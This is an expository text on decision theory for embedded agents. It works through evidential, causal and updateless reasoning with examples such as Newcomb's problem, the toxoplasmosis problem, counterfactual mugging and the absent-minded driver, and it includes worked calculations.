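An action can have a high expected utility because of what it brings about. It can also have one because it is a good sign about a fact the agent can neither observe nor change. The walker at the bridge avoided this complication, because its inclination to cross had nothing to do with the state of the planks. Suppose instead that its feet respond to firm planks in a way it does not notice, so its self-model gives crossing a probability of 0.6 if the bridge is firm and 0.3 if it is rotten. After the dull thud, the walker gives "firm" a probability of 0.4. Conditioning on crossing as well gives

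$$\rho(\text{firm} \mid h, \text{cross}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.57.$$

Crossing is now worth 5.7 instead of 4. The detour is still worth 5, so the walker crosses a bridge it would otherwise have avoided. The walker's only new evidence is the action it is considering.

### When an action is evidence

An embedded agent's weights on its hypotheses can move when it acts, and by Bayes' rule its belief about a hidden state $s$ moves in the same way:

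$$\rho(s \mid h, a) = \rho(s \mid h)\,\frac{\rho(a \mid s, h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad \rho(a \mid h) = \sum_{s'} \rho(s' \mid h)\,\rho(a \mid s', h).$$

The denominator averages the action's probability over the states, so $a$ is evidence about $s$ exactly when $\rho(a \mid s, h)$ differs between states that the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, the history "screens off" the action from the hidden state.

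With two states, odds are easier to work with. Crossing is twice as probable on a firm bridge as on a rotten one, so it doubles the odds of "firm", from 2:3 to 4:3. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so an action with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 would also double the odds.

An agent that already knows its history $h$ learns nothing more about the state of the world from its own choice of action if it knows its policy and knows that it chooses using only $h$ and private coin tosses. Its self-model then gives action $a$ the same probability, $\pi(a \mid h)$, in every state. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) assumes this in its proofs, so the agent's actions are fixed inputs that don't themselves change its beliefs about a hidden parameter. A similar condition applies to a model that learns from logs of past behaviour. According to *Outcome-Aware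 Agents* (2026), such a model can use its ordinary conditional probabilities to predict an action's effects if it conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.

An agent that does not know its own policy can learn about the environment from its actions, even if it chooses them using only $h$, because its actions are evidence about which policy it has, and the policy may be correlated with the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if policy and environment are independent in the agent's prior, its actions never affect its beliefs about the environment, and the ideal embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one.

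### Action-evidential and causal value

Everitt and colleagues define two values for a sequence of choices, one that uses the evidence from the next action and one that leaves it out. In their model the hidden state comes first, and the joint probability factors as

$$\rho(s, h) = \rho(s) \prod_{i} \rho(a_i \mid s, h_i)\,\rho(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i).$$

The action-evidential value conditions on the next action in the ordinary way:

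$$Q^{\text{aev},\pi}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h, a)\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{aev},\pi}(hae)\big].$$

The causal value replaces the conditional probability with an intervention:

$$Q^{\text{cau},\pi}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h, \text{do}(a))\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{cau},\pi}(hae)\big].$$

In both cases $V^{\pi}(h)$ is $Q^{\pi}(h, \pi(h))$, and it is zero after the last step. The notation $\text{do}(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, and means that something outside the system sets the action to $a$. To calculate its effect, one deletes the factor $\rho(a \mid s, h)$ from the product and keeps all the others. (A further version, the policy-evidential value, conditions on the agent's whole future policy.)

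Proposition 10 in the same paper expands the two predictions over the hidden state:

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_s \rho(s \mid h, a)\,\rho(e \mid s, h, a),$$
$$\rho(e \mid h, \text{do}(a)) = \sum_s \rho(s \mid h)\,\rho(e \mid s, h, a).$$

The last factor is the same in both lines, so both agents agree about what the action would lead to in each state. Their predictions of the next percept can differ only because they give the states different weights. Subtracting one line from the other gives

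$$\sum_s \big[\rho(s \mid h, a) - \rho(s \mid h)\big]\,\rho(e \mid s, h, a).$$

This is zero if the history screens off the action, since every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if the percept doesn't depend on $s$ once the agent has acted, which is why the walker's detour was worth 5 either way.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two values disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

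In the version that Everitt and colleagues work out, the hidden state is "full" or "empty", with a prior probability of 0.5 each, and $\varepsilon$ is the predictor's error rate. The agent's self-model gives one-boxing a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ if the box is full and $\varepsilon$ if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, an agent that conditions on one-boxing gives "full" a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and one that conditions on two-boxing gives it $\varepsilon$. The evidential values are

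$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 1{,}000{,}000 \quad \text{for one-boxing,}$$
$$1{,}000 + \varepsilon \times 1{,}000{,}000 \quad \text{for two-boxing.}$$

One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever $\varepsilon < 0.4995$, so it is better even if the predictor is right only 50.1 per cent of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its expected utility is 990,000, compared with 11,000 for two-boxing.

The causal calculation keeps the probability of "full" at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. (One calculation in the paper gives 500,500 for two-boxing, but half of 1,000 plus half of 1,001,000 is 501,000, as in the paper's later tables.) Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more under any prior, because it adds the contents of the transparent box in either state.

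Everitt and colleagues argue that situations with this structure are common, even if the predictor may sound far-fetched. Employers guess whether an employee will prove trustworthy, and parents guess what their children are up to. When the stakes are high, such guesses only have to be somewhat better than chance to matter.

### The toxoplasmosis problem

The evidential agent looks wise in Newcomb's problem but foolish in the toxoplasmosis problem, which has the same structure. A parasite makes its hosts unwell and also attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and the agent has to decide whether to pet it. Petting the kitten raises the agent's utility by 1, and having the parasite reduces its utility by 10. Half of all agents have the parasite. Agents with the parasite pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and agents without it do so with probability 0.2.

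| | Probability of parasite if it pets | Probability if it does not | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |
| Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |

For the evidential agent, petting the kitten brings one unit of pleasure but is also bad news that lowers expected utility by 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, so it hands the kitten back. The causal agent pets the kitten and gains the extra unit, because handing it back would have no effect on the parasite.

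Philosophers used to tell this story about smoking, with a hidden lesion that caused both the habit and cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer the kitten because smoking is now known to cause cancer.

### Newcomb with precommitment

In a two-step version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract comes before the prediction, and the predictor expects anyone who has signed to one-box. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the four policies have these values:

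| Policy | Action-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agent refuses the contract because it will one-box anyway and would pay \$300,000 for nothing. The causal agent signs because signing causes the million to be put in the box. It then one-boxes because, with the fine in place, taking both boxes loses \$1,000. If the contract were offered after the prediction, signing could not affect the box's contents, so the causal agent would refuse it.

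Strotz's savers also paid to bind themselves, but their preferences changed over time, whereas the causal agent wants money throughout and pays because someone is going to predict its choice. How much it will pay depends on its prior. If it assigns probability $p$ to the box being full when it refuses, refusing and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,p$, so it signs only if $p$ is below 0.699. The 0.5 in the table favors refusal, because agents that reliably two-box would find the box full about one time in a hundred and would average 11,000.

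### Actions already taken

Once the agent has acted, its action is part of $h$, and it is not obvious whether a causal agent should then count it as evidence. In the 2015 definition it does. The causal formula weights the hidden states by $\rho(s \mid h)$, an ordinary posterior, and for a past history this is

$$\rho(s \mid h) \propto \rho(s) \prod_i \rho(a_i \mid s, h_i)\,\rho(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i).$$

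The intervention deletes only the factor for the next action, so the factors for all past actions remain. Everitt and colleagues state that every kind of agent they define treats its past actions as evidence. In their closing discussion, however, they write that a causal agent does not treat its own actions as evidence at all, which contradicts their equations.

Meulemans and colleagues write down the same expression, $\rho(e \mid h, \text{do}(a))$, and refer readers to the 2015 paper for details. But they explain it as updating on percepts only, and that means different weights:

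$$\rho(s)\prod_i \rho(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i), \quad \text{rescaled to add to one.}$$

The choice matters when an outcome arrives late. Change the toxoplasmosis problem so that the agent enjoys the kitten at once but any illness appears one step later, after its last decision. The 2015 definition treats petting as an intervention when the agent predicts the first percept, but as part of the history when it predicts the second. Illness then has a probability of 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting, so the "causal" values are 1 − 8 = −7 for petting and −2 for not petting. These equal the evidential values, and the agent refuses the kitten. An agent that updates on percepts alone gets −4 and −5, as in the one-step problem, and pets it. Delaying the illness by one step should not make a causal agent choose like an evidential one, so this part of the 2015 recursion looks like a flaw. This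 doesn't show up in the paper's examples, because in each of them the payoff comes right after the action that provides the evidence.

One possible repair is to count the actions the agent has already taken as evidence and treat all later actions as interventions. But this can make the agent time-inconsistent. Suppose the agent can buy a cure for 7 before any illness appears. It initially gives the parasite a probability of 0.5, so the cure would save it 5 on average, which is less than the price. It therefore plans to pet the kitten and skip the cure, for an expected total of −4. After petting the kitten, it gives the parasite a probability of 0.8. The cure would now save it 8 on average, so it buys the cure. By its original beliefs, petting the kitten and buying the cure is worth −6, while doing neither is worth −5. A naive planner ends up with the −6. A sophisticated planner foresees this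 and refuses the kitten, so that it won't later buy a cure it currently considers too expensive.

The agent that updates only on percepts doesn't have this problem. It pets the kitten, turns down the cure and never changes its mind. But it ignores the evidence from its own past actions. If agents with the parasite do pet more kittens, and this agent is like them, then having petted one is a good reason to see a doctor.

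### Mistaking one's own pick for evidence

That "if" matters because an agent's self-model may describe somebody else. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, which is a perfect prediction of the expert.

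Now let an agent use the model to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it copies the expert's frequencies and picks a box at random, say box 1. Then it conditions on its pick:

$$\rho(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

Whichever box the agent picks, it is then certain that box holds the prize, but half the time it gets the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their agent imitates the expert, but an agent that maximised expected utility with the same model would make the same mistake. If the prize is worth 10 and the frog 0, it would value either box at 10, so it would turn down a sure 8 for a random pick with an expected value of 5.

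The error is in the factor $\rho(a \mid s, h)$, which the model sets to 1 and 0. Those values are correct for the expert, but the agent picks without knowing $s$, so its probability of opening box 1 is 0.5 wherever the prize is. With an accurate self-model, the two factors of 0.5 cancel, and each box has the correct probability of 0.5 of holding the prize. Ortega and colleagues get the same result by treating the pick as an intervention, which deletes the factor. They also do this for past actions, so their agent learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. This is the percept-only updating that Meulemans and colleagues attribute to the causal agent.

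Over many steps, the delusion reinforces itself. In a second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose an agent imitates this expert and conditions on its own pulls. Each time it pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by three, so the agent ends up doubling them after a failure. In three sample runs of twenty pulls, this agent settled on a wrong arm twice. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling explains how the agent can settle on a wrong arm.

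*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error in language models. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell" and then, with that guess now part of its input, continue as though Maxwell's authorship were established, because the people who wrote its training text usually knew whom they were naming.

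Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model on its own behaviour. They imagine a trader who knows which way a stock will move, and a model that learns from the trades without knowing what the trader knew. At first the model predicts a profit from every trade. Its own trades lose money half the time, and after retraining on them it predicts losses at that rate. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates the delusion in their setting. This is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' warning that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions, because the records of the model's trades contain real losses, while text that a model wrote by itself contains no percepts that could correct it.

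### The case for each reading

Defenders of the causal reading argue that an agent controls its action directly, so it should not change its mind about things the action cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gains 1,000 more than taking one in either case. Defenders of the evidential reading reply that, by Bayes' rule, an action that is more probable in one state than in another is evidence about the state, so an agent that ignores it discards information. In a 2009 survey that drew 931 responses from philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing.

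Everitt and colleagues propose judging decision rules by how much utility the agents who follow them end up with. By this standard, causal decision theory fails Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer, and evidential decision theory fails the toxoplasmosis problem because petting the kitten is worth an extra unit of utility. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

This test is less even-handed than it looks. If the numbers in the toxoplasmosis problem are right, agents that refuse the kitten really are better off on average, at −2 against −7, just as one-boxers are. To say that petting wins, one has to look at what happens to agents that follow a given rule. Evidential agents all refuse the kitten, with or without the parasite. Half of them have it, so they average −5. Causal agents all pet it and average −4. But then the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are false of both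 groups. An agent that follows either rule is equally likely to pet the kitten whether it has the parasite or not, and its action is no evidence about anything. The evidential agent's mistake is therefore the one made by the agent with the two boxes, which used someone else's probabilities as its self-model. (The tickle defence of evidential decision theory reaches a similar conclusion by another route.)

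The same check does not remove the correlation in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who can tell what an agent's decision rule will recommend is still right about agents that follow the rule. Evidential agents average 990,000 and causal agents 11,000. So the causal reading is a useful safeguard when the correlation comes from data about other agents, but a disadvantage when it comes from the agent's own way of deciding. Committed causal theorists will reject the second claim. They can say that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that anyone facing two boxes that are already full or empty should still take both.

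MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, locate the dispute in an intermediate step. Taking an action may change what kind of person I think I am, and so change how I expect others to see me and how I expect people like me to behave. Meulemans and colleagues allow that step and build their agents on the evidential reading for two reasons. It opens up ways for similar agents to cooperate, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason is one of convenience, and models that can only estimate conditional probabilities also fall into self-delusion unless their self-models are accurate.

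### What belongs in the hidden state

To calculate a causal value, but not an evidential one, someone must first decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state and which are chance in the environment. Everitt and colleagues show this by merging all the hidden states into one while keeping every probability of an action or percept given the history. The evidential values stay the same because they depend only on those probabilities. The causal values become equal to the evidential ones because, with only one hidden state, an action can't provide evidence about which state is the actual one.

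In the merged model of Newcomb's problem with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a million dollars follows one-boxing with probability 0.99 and two-boxing with probability 0.01, as if by chance. Intervening on the action does not change these probabilities, so the causal agent now one-boxes. Each history has the same probability under both models, so no amount of data drawn from that distribution could distinguish them.

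A causal theorist can answer that the merged model is wrong, because the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. That is a good answer when we are told the order of events, but an agent that has only its history may have to guess it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with the prize and the frog. If the expert's choice of box moved the prize into it, the records would look the same, and an agent that picked at random would be right to expect the prize every time. Under the intervention, the probability of finding the prize is 0.5 in one causal story and 1 in the other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) adds that the agent needs a causal graph in which its own action is a single node, and expresses doubt that causal reasoning would find the best action even with a satisfactory graph. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and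 chance.

Exploration can settle some of these cases. If an agent chooses a box by tossing a coin and finds the frog half the time, it learns that its choice does not move the frog. Exploration helps less against a predictor who can foresee deliberate choices but not coin tosses. The agent would find the opaque box full equally often whichever action the coin selected, and it still would not know what to expect when it chose deliberately.

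## Choosing the next action or the whole policy

An agent following the decision rule waits until it has a history $h$ and then compares the actions available to it. It could instead compare whole policies before its first step and then follow the best one, whatever it observes. In many problems, including the walker's choice at the bridge, both methods lead to the same actions.

Before tapping the planks, the walker has four policies to choose from, because it will hear either a thud or a clear ring and can cross or take the detour after each. With the earlier numbers, the probability of a ring is 0.625 and the probability of a thud is 0.375.

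| After a ring | After a thud | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Cross | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 |
| Cross | Detour | 6 + 1.875 = 7.875 |
| Detour | Cross | 3.125 + 1.5 = 4.625 |
| Detour | Detour | 3.125 + 1.875 = 5 |

The best policy takes the detour after a thud, and the walker also chose the detour when it heard one. The walker compared 4 for crossing with 5 for the detour. In the table, both values are multiplied by 0.375, giving 1.5 for crossing and 1.875 for the detour.

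### When the two methods agree

The general argument is short. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ takes $a$ at the first step and, after each percept $e$, takes $a' = \pi(ae)$ at the second. Its expected utility in advance is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_e \rho(e \mid a)\Big[\sum_{e'} \rho(e' \mid ae, a')\,U(aea'e')\Big].$$

The bracket is $\mathbb{E}[U \mid ae, a']$, which is what the agent maximises if it waits until it has reached $ae$. The action planned for one percept appears only in that percept's bracket, so the agent can choose the best $a'$ for each bracket separately. Multiplying a bracket by $\rho(e \mid a)$ doesn't change which $a'$ is best. The best policy therefore plans the actions that the decision rule would select later, and backward induction extends the argument to any finite lifetime. (If a percept has probability zero, the advance calculation ignores what the policy does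 after it, so a policy can be best in advance and still plan something foolish for a history that never occurs.)

The argument requires the utility function to stay the same throughout and the agent to remember enough to plan a different action after each percept. It also requires the environment to respond only to the actions the agent takes, so that $\rho(e \mid a)$ is the same whatever $\pi$ prescribes at other histories. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard result that, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal in advance if and only if it is time consistent. The paper's model meets the requirement on the environment because its chance moves have fixed probabilities.

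Under these conditions a free observation can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can always plan to ignore it.

### The later policy as evidence

The second condition fails if the agent's plans are evidence about a hidden state. An action-evidential agent uses only its next action as evidence, but Everitt and colleagues also define a version that uses everything the agent plans to do. The policy-evidential value is

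$$Q^{\text{pev},\pi}(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid h, a, \pi_{\text{later}})\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{pev},\pi}(hae)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{later}}$ is the event that all the agent's later actions, up to the end of its lifetime, agree with $\pi$. The lifetime has to be finite because an infinite sequence of planned actions typically has probability zero. At the last step there are no later actions, and the value is the same as the action-evidential one.

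The two versions differ in a two-step toxoplasmosis problem. It keeps the numbers of the one-step problem (half of all agents infected, a loss of 10 from illness, a gain of 1 from petting, and petting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2), but the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. An infected agent that skips the doctor falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten and falls ill afterwards. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten.

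An evidential agent that meets the kitten leaves it alone. Doing so lowers its probability of having the parasite to 1/21, so not petting is worth −10/21, while petting is worth about −3.4. This leaves two serious candidates, seeing the doctor for −4 or skipping the doctor and not petting. On the action version, skipping leads to immediate illness with probability 2/5 and to a kitten with probability 3/5, so it is worth

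$$\tfrac{2}{5}\times(-10) + \tfrac{3}{5}\times\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) = -\tfrac{30}{7} \approx -4.3,$$

and the agent sees the doctor. On the policy version, the agent also conditions on its plan to leave any kitten alone. The three courses of events that fit the plan have these probabilities:

| After skipping the doctor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Infected, ill at once | 10/100 |
| Infected, meets a kitten, leaves it alone | 1/100 |
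| Healthy, meets a kitten, leaves it alone | 20/100 |

They add up to 31/100, so immediate illness has a probability of 10/31 and a kitten 21/31. (The paper prints 20/31 for illness at one point, but the two would then add up to more than one, and its final sum uses 10/31.) Skipping the doctor is now worth

$$\tfrac{10}{31}\times(-10) + \tfrac{21}{31}\times\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) = -\tfrac{110}{31} \approx -3.5,$$

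which beats −4, so the agent stays away from the doctor.

That result depends on an arbitrary number. The formal model requires an action at every step, so an agent that is already ill still takes a meaningless second action, and Everitt and colleagues give the planned one a probability of 1/2. This halves the weight of immediate illness, from 20/100 to 10/100. If the planned action has probability $q$ instead, skipping the doctor is worth

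$$-10 \times \frac{0.2q + 0.01}{0.2q + 0.21}.$$

With $q = 1$, as if there were no second action, this is −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor after all. With $q = 0.01$ the value is about −0.6, because the agent can make illness look improbable by planning to do something rare whenever it is ill.

Everitt and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which an agent plans to act improbably on rainy days in order to make rain less likely. They argue that most such plans are time-inconsistent, because when it does rain, the improbable action is usually not the best one. But the ill agent is indifferent between its meaningless actions, so its plan is time-consistent.

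The intended idea still works if the agent treats as evidence what it would do if it met a kitten, whether or not it meets one. An infected agent would leave the kitten alone with probability 0.2 and a healthy one with probability 0.8, so being disposed to leave it alone lowers the probability of the parasite from 0.5 to 0.2. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, whatever the value of $q$.

Even so, it is bad advice for agents that actually follow the policy-evidential rule. As in the one-step problem, they all leave kittens alone, so they learn nothing from their disposition. By skipping the doctor, they average −5 when they could have averaged −4.

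### Why causal agents have only one version

A causal agent could also intervene on its whole future policy, but this would not change its prediction of the next percept. With one later step, the prediction is

$$\sum_{e'} \sum_s \rho(s \mid h)\,\rho(e \mid s, h, a)\,\rho(e' \mid s, hae, a') = \sum_s \rho(s \mid h)\,\rho(e \mid s, h, a).$$

The intervention removes the probability of the later action $a'$ from the sum. In each state the probabilities of the later percepts add up to one, so they drop out too, leaving the prediction from intervening on $a$ alone. Proposition 7 in Everitt and colleagues extends this to any number of steps. If the agent conditioned on $a'$ instead, the factor $\rho(a' \mid s, hae)$ would stay in the sum and give more weight to states in which the planned action is probable.

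The proposition covers only the next percept. A causal agent that counts its past actions as evidence can still abandon a plan later, as the buyer of the toxoplasmosis cure did.

### Newcomb with looking

Now let the agent look inside the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not the agent looks, and looking is free. The values from Everitt and colleagues are:

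| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

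Looking and then one-boxing has a policy-evidential value of 990,000, as high as any policy in the table. But once the agent has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. Two-boxing is then worth 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000 if the box is full, and 1,000 rather than 0 if it is empty. The best time-consistent policy is to one-box without looking, and both kinds of evidential agent choose it.

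An evidential agent would pay not to look, because it will two-box if it does. Looking reduces its expected utility from 990,000 to 501,000 on the action version and to 11,000 on the policy version. The policy version's figure is the better forecast, as it was for reliable two-boxers in the original problem. A causal agent is indifferent to looking because it two-boxes either way.

In the last two rows, the agent's response depends on what it sees. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty always proves the predictor wrong, so an infallible predictor could never face such an agent. If the agent instead one-boxes only when the box is full, the predictor is right whether or not it fills the box, so it could leave the box empty every time. *Embedded Agency* concludes more generally that a predictor can steer an agent by choosing what to tell it, but that the agent chooses its pattern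 of responses in the first place.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) makes the conflict between policy and action sharper. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

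$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Then the coin lands heads. Given this history, paying is worth −100 and refusing 0, so an agent that follows the decision rule refuses. Policy-evidential value doesn't help, because it covers the policy from the present onwards and the agent has already ruled out tails.

The proof of agreement fails because the action planned for heads also affects what happens after tails. That action appears in two brackets, but once the agent reaches heads, it maximises only one of them.

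A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure but no uncanny predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card, each with probability 0.5, and may show it to Bob. Bob, whose payoff rewards him for stating his true belief, then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If Alice sees a low card, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. She would therefore like to commit to secrecy before the draw, even though she will want to show a low card once she holds it.

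### The updateless reply

One response is to have the agent choose the whole policy using its initial beliefs, and then do what that policy prescribes for the history it finds itself in:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \qquad a = \pi^*(h).$$

An agent of this kind is "updateless". It still responds to what it observes, as the walker does when it follows the best policy in the first table, but it doesn't recalculate the policy's value with new probabilities. It pays the \$100, and it keeps its low card hidden. This idea is half of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies.

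*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* supports choosing a whole policy with two stories of blackmail. In the first, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy trading agent \$150 million each unless the agent pays \$100 million. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since losing \$100 million is better than losing \$150 million. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus.

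Evidential agents do badly in the second story. The agent owns shares in a company and will lose \$150 million if the company has a scandal, which has a probability of 0.4 per cent. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay \$100 million on request. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because it reasons that paying means there is no scandal, for a loss of \$100 million, and that refusing means there is one, for a loss of \$150 million. But a policy of paying loses \$100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing loses \$0.6 million, all of it from scandals that would have happened under either policy.

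The paper's general argument is that an agent choosing policies can always act as if it had updated on its observations, because updating is one of the available policies, while an agent that must update can't always act as if it hadn't. This shows that the best policy is at least as good as updating when both are judged from the start, which is a strong reason to build an updateless agent if one is designing it before the coin toss.

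The agent that has already seen heads knows it will never receive the \$10,000, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a]$ gives no weight to what would have happened after tails. By its current beliefs, paying just loses \$100. A defender of updating can accept that the agent should have bound itself before the toss if it could, and that doing so would have been worth up to \$4,950. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that didn't bind itself should act as if it had.

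An updateless agent must also decide which earlier standpoint to plan from. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that the best advance policy for a causal agent depends on this choice. If Newcomb's predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any time after birth would still two-box. The earlier self also has to foresee every situation the later self might face. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a deep difficulty, because a realistic agent thinks of new possibilities over time. An agent whose initial beliefs never included muggers of this kind has no sensible advance policy for meeting one.

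### The absent-minded driver

The other condition was memory. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. His recorded history is the same at both, so he can't plan a different action for each.

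Let $p$ be his probability of continuing at an exit. In advance, the trip is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting is worth 0 and never exiting is worth 1, so the driver gains by choosing at random. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can help in this way only if an agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it.

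Now he reaches an exit and wonders which one it is. Over 300 trips at $p = 2/3$ he would pass 300 first exits and 200 second ones, so he gives the first a probability of $\alpha = 3/5$. In general,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

If the driver always exits, he must be at the first exit, but if he never exits, he is equally likely to be at either one. His belief about where he is therefore depends on his own policy. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's theory does not allow a state to depend on the agent's own actions.

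### Two ways to reconsider

Their driver reconsiders his plan at the exit, supposing that he can choose a new probability $p$ for this exit and any still to come. He maximises

$$\alpha\,[4p(1-p) + p^2] + (1-\alpha)\,[4(1-p) + p],$$

and the best choice is $p = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\alpha = 3/5$ this is 1/3, so he now wants to continue half as often as he planned. He has learned nothing, since he knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences are the same.

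The new plan isn't stable either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should think there is a 3/4 chance that he is at the first exit, and it is then best to continue with probability 1/2. If he keeps revising his plan this way, he settles on continuing with probability 4/9, which is the only time-consistent policy by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition. Before he sets out, its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

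Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ but that there is no paradox. On their view, the driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3. His two options are then worth

$$\tfrac{3}{5} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{5} \times 4 = \tfrac{8}{5} \quad \text{for exiting,}$$
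$$\tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{5} \times 1 = \tfrac{8}{5} \quad \text{for continuing.}$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. At any other $p$, one option would be strictly better and he would want to change.

The algebra explains why the two drivers differ. A small increase in $p$ at the first exit changes the advance value at a rate of $4 - 3p$, and a small increase at the second changes it at a rate of $-3p$. The best plan makes the sum of the two zero:

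$$(4 - 3p) - 3p = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The reconsidering driver counts the second effect twice, at the first exit as part of his future and at the second exit as his present choice. His condition is $(4-3p) - 3p - 3p = 0$, which gives $p = 4/9$. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver counts each effect once, which is a good reason to prefer their calculation, at least if the aim is to keep to the best advance plan.

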